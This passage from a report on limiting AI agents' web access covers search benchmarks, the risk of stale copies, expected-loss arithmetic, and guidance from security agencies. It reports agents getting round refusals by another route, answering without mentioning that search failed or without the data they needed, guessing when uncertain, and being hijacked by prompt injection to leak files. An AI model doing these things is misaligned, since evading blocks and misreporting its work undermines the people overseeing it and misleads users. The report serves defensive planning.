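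Regulations are good candidates for an internal copy. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, with and without web search, on the international rules for shipping dangerous goods. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions and looked up information in the rules' table of more than 3,000 entries, which specify how to pack, label and position each substance on a ship.

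| Model | Table lookups, without → with search | Exam questions, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% → 81.9% | 53.6% → 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9% → 87.8% | 65.9% → 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% → 69.3% | 57.9% → 51.0% |

Search helped on every lookup test but, on average, made almost no difference on the exam questions. Each model answered each question only once, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Search made lookups 538 times as expensive for Claude and 45 times as expensive for GPT, while Gemini's cost about the same.

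A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 89.6% on the lookups without search, slightly better than the best small model did with it. But it got only about half of the stowage codes right, and these include instructions such as keeping a substance away from living quarters. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells training in these rules, say anything short of 100% is a regulatory failure in practice. Shipping companies already use software that applies the rules mechanically. An AI system connected to that software would not need to search the web or recall the table accurately.

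### Long research tasks

Restricting web access should hurt research tasks most, because they can take dozens of searches, each depending on what the last one found. The evidence is also thinnest for these tasks. No current test seems to report the same research agent's scores on both the live web and a stored collection.

Live search is hard to test fairly, because pages and rankings change between one run and the next. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) deals with this by putting difficult research questions to a fixed collection of documents. *CORE* (2026), which used it to compare research systems running on GPT-5.4 and two other models, gives its size as 830 questions and 100,000 documents. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes how an agent works in a closed collection of this kind:

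1. The agent sends a query to a tool that looks like web search. The software searches the stored pages instead.
2. It returns up to 20 results, each with a title, address, date and short extract, and keeps the full texts ready.
3. The agent asks to open one of the addresses. The software gives it the stored text, and it refuses any address that did not come from a search in the same run.

With cached browsing, no request leaves the company's machines if the collection of saved pages is stored on them. Developers routinely run capable research agents this way, so the method works. But benchmark scores would overstate how well an agent would do with a company's own collection, because benchmark builders make sure their collection contains the answers, and a company can't do that for questions nobody has asked yet.

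The closest thing to a direct comparison of performance with and without web access is a test of Claude Mythos Preview on a 2,500-question academic exam. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page that summarises Anthropic's results, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included code execution as well as web search, so the web's share of the 7.9-point gain is unknown. Exam questions also have settled answers, unlike a question about whether a competitor is in trouble.

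The evidence on training is clearer. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that small research agents trained on static or simulated web data did consistently worse than those trained on the live web. A company that trains its own agent could train it on the open web with harmless questions, then remove its web access before giving it anything private.

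### What a stored collection can replace

Whether a stored copy will do depends on how often the facts change and how often someone refreshes the copy. Suppose a fact changes at random, once every D days on average, and the company renews its copy every T days. At a random moment, the chance that the copy is out of date is

1 − (D/T) × (1 − e^(−T/D)).

| How often the fact changes, on average | Copy renewed daily | Copy renewed weekly | Copy renewed every 30 days |
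|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 37% | 86% | 97% |
| Weekly | 7% | 37% | 77% |
| Yearly | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| Every five years | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Manuals for a particular machine, published research and most statutes belong in the bottom half of the table, and relying on a monthly copy of them loses very little. The shipping code is even easier to keep current because it changes on a known date. Its next amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the company can have the new text ready by then. Market prices are at the other extreme, and even a daily copy of them is often wrong.

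The averages understate the problem when people ask about a fact because it has just changed. A lawyer checks a precedent when an appeal court may have overturned it, and a copy made the day before the ruling doesn't show that it is out of date. A bank screening a customer cares most about the names added to a sanctions list that morning. A coding agent that chooses a package from last month's records can install a version with a vulnerability announced yesterday, which attackers can learn about from the same announcement.

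A company can often get new information without giving the model live browsing. A scheduled program could download the whole sanctions list every hour, or subscribe to a price feed or a database of software flaws. The program makes the same request each time, whatever the model is working on, so the request contains nothing from the customer's file. The downloaded text can still corrupt an answer, like any outside text, but an instruction hidden in it cannot make the model send a web request.

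Collecting sources on a schedule works only for those that somebody has thought of in advance. It doesn't help an analyst who needs a local newspaper's report of a factory fire, because no schedule would have included it.

### Stale and invented answers

A system that can't look something up may say so, or it may answer anyway, and models differ in how often they do each. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time on a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge, up 14 points from Opus 4.8, because it answers more often when it is uncertain. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model fails to get right, so Opus 5 guesses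 about half the time when it doesn't know something.

Opus 5 is also among the models that best resist prompt injection. If a company picks it for that reason and then turns off web access, the model is fairly likely to guess at what it can't look up.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as Astra. The card's text gives only the ratio, not the two rates, and OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to prevent such deception. The ratio still suggests that training can reduce the problem.

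Boundary-Bench accidentally produced an example of an agent answering without its source. One task required the agent to count the tokens in a dataset, but the strict policy blocked the Hugging Face file it needed. The agent still submitted the correct number in 13 runs. In one run that the researchers describe, the request for the file failed and the agent gave the exact answer without counting anything. It may have remembered the number from its training data. The automatic checker marked the runs as successes because it checked only the number. If the dataset had changed since training, the same behaviour would have produced a confident wrong answer that looked no different from a right one.

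Some agents respond to a barrier by looking for a way past it. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces where a system had just refused them access or displayed a warning. The right response was to respect the refusal or warning, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried to finish the task by another route in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off its other safeguards. For the agents in Boundary-Bench, finding a package on a different listed server was sensible, but the same persistence can lead an agent to take data from a source the company never meant it to use.

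The company can make stale answers easier to spot without relying on the model to flag them. The software that retrieves stored pages records when it saved each one, so it can print the date beside the answer. A reader who sees that an exchange rate is 19 days old will know to check it. The software can also display a notice whenever search was off or a request failed.

### Staff who work around the restriction

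A restriction protects data only while people keep using the restricted tool. An employee whose approved assistant can't open a page may paste the client's question into a personal account on another service, where the company has no contract, no logs and no control over what happens to the data. This is a practical example of Javvad Malik's objection to blanket bans.

People switch off controls that interrupt them, as many Claude Code users do with permission requests. But this evidence comes from a vendor and concerns approval prompts, which are more irritating than a missing web page, so it is a weak basis for estimating how many people would move to another product if web access were restricted.

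A rough calculation shows how many it would take to matter. Suppose the restriction removes 90% of the risk from each sensitive task done in the approved assistant, and that the same task in an unapproved one is five times as risky as it was before the restriction. If a share s of the tasks moves, the total risk relative to the original is

0.1 × (1 − s) + 5 × s.

This reaches 1 when s is about 18%. Beyond that point, the company would have been safer leaving web access on. If the unapproved assistant is 20 times as risky, the limit falls to about 4.5%. If it is no riskier than the approved one was with web access, the restriction can't increase the overall risk, however many people switch. These inputs are invented, and a firm would have to estimate its own. Its network logs can help with part of the estimate, since they record traffic to other AI services from office computers, but they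 won't include anything from an employee's phone.

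## Choosing a level of web access for a given workflow

Staff have less reason to work around a restriction if the company applies it only to the workflows that need it. A lawyer reviewing a confidential contract and a colleague comparing the prices of office chairs can use the same AI model with very different levels of web access. The right level for a workflow depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

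### Five questions about a workflow

1. What private data and credentials can the system reach? The answer should include its memory of earlier chats, its connected apps and any account the user is logged in to. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over.
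2. Does the task need information newer than a stored copy could provide? If it doesn't, live browsing adds risk and very little value. The accountants' professional body, in ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2 six safeguards*, would have firms ask whether an agent needs the internet at all, since it may not need everything an employee needs.
3. Which exits would remain after the restriction? An assistant that cannot browse may still send email, or write a message that loads an outside image when somebody opens it.
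4. Could anyone undo the harm? A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot recall a leaked contract. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.
5. Would someone attack this workflow in particular? Few people would plan an attack on a school newsletter, but a takeover bid is worth months of effort to the right thief.

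If the system can't reach private data, or has no remaining way to send data out, the company only has to consider false answers and unwanted actions. If it can do both, the company has to weigh the risk against the value of browsing, and a rough calculation helps with this.

### An expected-loss model

The average yearly loss from data theft is

tasks per year × chance that a task meets an attack × chance that the attack works × chance that an exit is open × loss per incident.

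Suppose a firm runs 10,000 tasks a year with live browsing. One task in a thousand meets an attack, 1% of attacks work, an exit is always open, and each theft costs $2 million. These figures are all invented, as are the others in this example. The expected loss is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 1 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 a year.

Browsing is worth keeping if it saves the firm $300,000 a year in staff time. If the files are more valuable, it is not worth keeping unless the firm separates research from action, so that data can leave only 5% of the time.

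| Arrangement | Loss per incident | Chance an exit is open | Expected loss per year | Worth it for $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live browsing, ordinary files | $2 million | 100% | $200,000 | Yes |
| Live browsing, valuable files | $20 million | 100% | $2 million | No |
| Separation, valuable files | $20 million | 5% | $100,000 | Yes |

With the valuable files, the firm breaks even when an exit is open 15% of the time. It could also break even with a more resistant model, but the attack success rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.15%. Even Trajectory Labs' result of no successes in 720 attempts can't establish a rate that low.

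The firm has more than two options, so comparing the loss with the value of browsing isn't quite enough. Suppose separation costs $60,000 a year to run and preserves only $240,000 of the value, since some findings don't fit the form. With the ordinary files, the expected loss under separation is $10,000, so the firm gains $170,000 a year. Open browsing gains only $100,000, even though its value exceeds its expected loss. Open browsing is better only if an incident costs less than about $1.26 million.

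An average also doesn't show how rarely the loss occurs. Ten attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, give a 9.6% chance of at least one theft, so the firm would have no thefts in about nine years out of ten. A first year without a theft is therefore almost no evidence that the decision was right. A firm that a $20 million loss would bankrupt should also pay for more protection than the average loss would justify.

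The formula covers only theft, and separating the agents doesn't reduce the loss from false answers. If the same attacks corrupted answers instead, and each attack cost the firm $500,000, it would lose an average of $50,000 a year with or without separation.

### Why targeted attacks break the model

The model treats each rate as fixed, but an attacker who wants a particular firm's files can raise all of them. They can find out which trade magazines the workflow reads, plant text there and revise it until it works. A design that leaves an exit open 5% of the time against random attacks may fail every time against someone who has found it. An attack that works on one task will probably keep working on later tasks until somebody notices.

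Attack rates also tend to be highest where the loss would be largest, because attackers have more to gain from valuable files. A writer from the security company Sophos argues in SC Media that agents need freedom to act to be useful, and that this freedom makes them targets. A firm will therefore underestimate its risk if it takes the attack rate from a survey of random web pages and the loss from its most valuable file.

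Even the rate of untargeted attacks changes over time. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If the chance of meeting an attack rose by the same proportion, the expected loss on the ordinary files would go from $200,000 to $264,000. A second 32% rise would take it to about $348,000, and browsing would no longer be worth it.

For a workflow that someone might target, it is easier to estimate the risk per year than per task. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody goes after the valuable files, and a 60% chance that they eventually hijack the agent. With an exit always open, the expected loss from targeted attacks alone is

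0.05 × 0.6 × $20,000,000 = $600,000 a year.

If separation stops half of these attackers rather than 95%, $300,000 of that loss remains. The $100,000 from untargeted attacks brings the total to $400,000, which reverses the answer a third time.

These inputs are no easier to measure than the others, but they lead to a question that people in the business can discuss. With open browsing and a 60% attack success rate, the firm breaks even when the chance of being targeted is 2.5% a year. In a takeover, the question is whether there is more than a one-in-forty chance that someone will try to steal the bid this year. If the partners think there is, the firm should keep the files away from the agent that browses, or block every route it can find for data to leave.

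### Four workflows

The five questions give different answers for four common kinds of work.

| Workflow | Private data | Needs current pages? | Can someone undo the harm? | Likely target? | Level of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing confidential contracts | The contracts | Rarely | No | Often | None |
| Public market research | Only what the questions reveal | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Live reading |
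| Coding agent with credentials | Source code and access keys | Sometimes | Code changes yes, leaked data no | Often | Listed domains |
| Clinician's question about new guidance | The patient's record | Yes | Not always | Rarely | Listed domains, before the record opens |

In contract review, the other side has usually written part of the document, so it can plant an injection even if the assistant never opens a web page. Live browsing would give that injection a way to send out confidential data and would add little to the review, because the firm can keep statutes and past rulings on its own servers. A lawyer who needs a judgment issued that morning can look it up in an ordinary browser. The firm should also prevent the assistant from sending email and loading outside images.

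This arrangement makes frequent approval requests unnecessary. *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, agrees with Meta's Rule of Two that an agent with all three risky properties needs human approval or another strong check. An assistant that can only read a contract and write comments for the lawyer has just two of them. An injection could still make it describe a one-sided indemnity clause as standard, so the lawyer has to read the important clauses.

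Even with no web access, the text of the contract is sent to the company that runs the model, unless the law firm runs its own. The NCSC's strictest level of network restriction therefore combines a locally hosted model with no external connections. Most firms accept the AI provider as a contractor, but if a client does not, removing the browsing tool is not enough.

For market research on public companies, the assistant can browse freely in a fresh session with no memory, connected apps or logged-in accounts. At the rates in the example and a loss of $5,000 per incident, the expected loss is $500 a year. The larger danger is that a page promoting its owner's product will distort the findings, so the researcher has to check the sources. Pasting the finished report into an assistant that holds client files also carries over any injected text, so that second assistant must have no way to send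 data out. If the questions are secret, as in the Harrow takeover, the researcher should work from a purchased database instead.

A coding agent mostly needs packages and documentation, so a domain allowlist suits it. Boundary-Bench suggests that a generous list reduces the agent's usefulness fairly little on tasks that remain possible. The access keys need more protection than the list provides. The NCSC suggests a proxy that adds a key to each request, so the agent never holds the key. But SC Media points out that a hijacked agent still writes the request, so it could make a general-purpose proxy send the key to an attacker's address.

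A stronger version puts each key in a small separate program. The agent chooses an operation, such as listing the firewall's rules, and supplies its parameters. The program sends the request to a fixed address in a fixed format and returns only the result. The Sophos article found no single project that provides all of this, so a company would have to build part of it. A simpler measure is to tie each key to one host and have it expire when the job ends. Neither measure prevents a hijacked agent from misusing an operation it is allowed to perform, so changes to a live database still need a person's approval.

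The company also has to protect the settings. Coding agents often keep some of their restrictions in a file in the project folder, and an agent that can edit this file could loosen them. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from changing any such file, even with the user's approval, so that the user has to edit it by hand.

The clinician's question is the hardest of the four, because it involves private data and current information at once. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether guidance published on Monday changes the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. The research needs the name of the drug and the condition, but not the patient's name or history. The work could run in this order:

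1. The doctor picks the drug and the condition from menus, and ordinary software turns the choices into a search. The model adds nothing to it.
2. The software searches a short list of official guideline publishers, fetches the relevant document and records its date.
3. It closes the connection for the rest of the session.
4. Only then does the assistant open the patient's record and compare it with the guidance.
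5. The doctor reads the passage that the assistant relied on and decides the dose.

A prompt injection in the guidance could not send the record's contents out, because web access would already be off when the record was opened. Fetching is restricted to official publishers mainly to keep the answer accurate, since a wrong dose could do more harm than a leak. If the fetch fails, the assistant should stop and tell the doctor, because an answer from memory would rely on last year's guidance. More generally, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and pass the problem to a person.

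### What the official guidance and the SANS guidance recommend

The agencies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the NCSC, released their joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this advice. In September, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance for companies that already run agents or are building them.

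None of the three would rely on the model's instructions or built-in safeguards. Rittenhouse and Johnson say "the model is never the control", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. All three would give an agent only the permissions its task requires and have a person approve high-impact actions. The NCSC and the SANS and AWS guidance both recommend denying access by default and then permitting what the work needs.

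The NCSC would block network connections by default and permit the required ones through an allowlist. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that, where a list is too blunt, the agency suggests a proxy that holds any communication outside the agreed limits until a person approves it. Rittenhouse and Johnson would apply default denial to each tool call instead, using a policy engine that evaluates what the call affects and what would happen if it went wrong. The engines they name include Cedar, from AWS.

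A sensitive workflow probably needs both a network rule and a check on the agent's calls. A network rule would have let Claude Cowork upload the stolen file because the destination was on the rule's list of allowed destinations, whereas a check on the call could have blocked sending a client's file to an unfamiliar account. But only the network rule covers programs that the agent starts.

The joint guidance requires more human approval than would be practical for many products. It lists network egress, along with system resets and the deletion of critical records, among the actions that need a human checkpoint because an error could do serious harm. If a company applied this to every request, an agent that reads 100 pages for a report would need 100 approvals, and people approve such requests almost automatically. The NCSC's arrangement is more workable, since routine connections go through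 the list and a person considers only the unusual ones. Rittenhouse and Johnson let low-impact actions run unattended if the system's confidence is high. But confidence is poor evidence if an injection has influenced the decision, so the decision to let an action run unattended has to depend mainly on its impact.

The largest disagreement is about whether an agent should do sensitive work at all. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out a coding agent with credentials for live systems, even if its domain list were short. The advice might not apply to the contract assistant, which only comments, because the agencies define an agent partly by its ability to act without human intervention. The NCSC's August advice is less restrictive. For particularly high-risk activities, it recommends a disconnected environment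 with tools and information downloaded beforehand, which implies that some organisations will carry out such activities.

The joint guidance draws on the US standards institute, NIST, mainly for its zero trust architecture, a design that verifies the identity and permissions behind every request, even those from inside the company's network. The agencies apply this to AI agents by having a central service check each request as it happens. They give the example of an organisation that checks permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker later use an approval that should have expired.

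None of this advice gives a threshold. A company has to decide what counts as sensitive, how much risk it can tolerate and how many hours of staff time a safer design is worth. *Securing AI testing environments* (ASD's ACSC, 12 November 2026), the newest official text, doesn't settle these questions, because it covers tests of AI agents for cyber security work and excludes agents in production.

A cautious start can supply some of the missing information. The joint guidance recommends introducing agents in phases and expanding their access as evidence accumulates, and the NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when people are there to watch. Rittenhouse and Johnson want at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before a company tunes its alarms, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security notes that those agents are running throughout that period.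 A company can limit the danger by giving them their narrowest access until the alarms are tuned.

### Who may grant exceptions

Any restriction will eventually block something a person urgently needs. Under the official texts, the agent must not decide for itself whether to lift it. The joint guidance says that the people who design or operate the system determine when an action needs human approval, and that an agent may not change its own privileges. The NCSC wants named individuals or groups to be responsible for what an agent does, and ICAEW wants a named person for every agent. But the person responsible for an agent is not necessarily the right person to widen its access, and this advice doesn't identify who is.

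NVIDIA comes closest, since it would let a coding agent's user approve blocked actions one at a time, within limits set by the user's company. This works for a developer who needs a single package, but it is less suitable for a lawyer who wants to turn browsing on for a week, because the client bears most of the loss for the lawyer's convenience.

A sensible rule would give that decision to whoever is responsible for the data, such as the partner in charge of the client or the hospital's head of information governance. The security team would choose the narrowest technical change that meets the need. Nobody would approve their own request, and a deputy would have the same authority at night, since people who can't get an answer will use their phones. Help Net Security cites IBM research from 2025 in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI use paid an average of $670,000 more per breach.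 Such organisations may be careless in other ways too, but the correlation is a reason to make the approved route quick.

Each exception also needs an end date. With the valuable files in the example, open browsing has an expected loss of $200 per task. An exception that covers 40 tasks in one afternoon adds $8,000 in expected loss. If nobody removes it, it adds $2 million over a year of 10,000 tasks. The software should therefore end the exception automatically. It should also record who approved the exception and for which workflow.

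Removing access can be much quicker. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend automatic cut-offs that suspend an agent when it crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person to confirm. The NCSC wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately, including by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. If the alarm is false, some work is lost, but the person responsible for the data can restore access after checking the logs.
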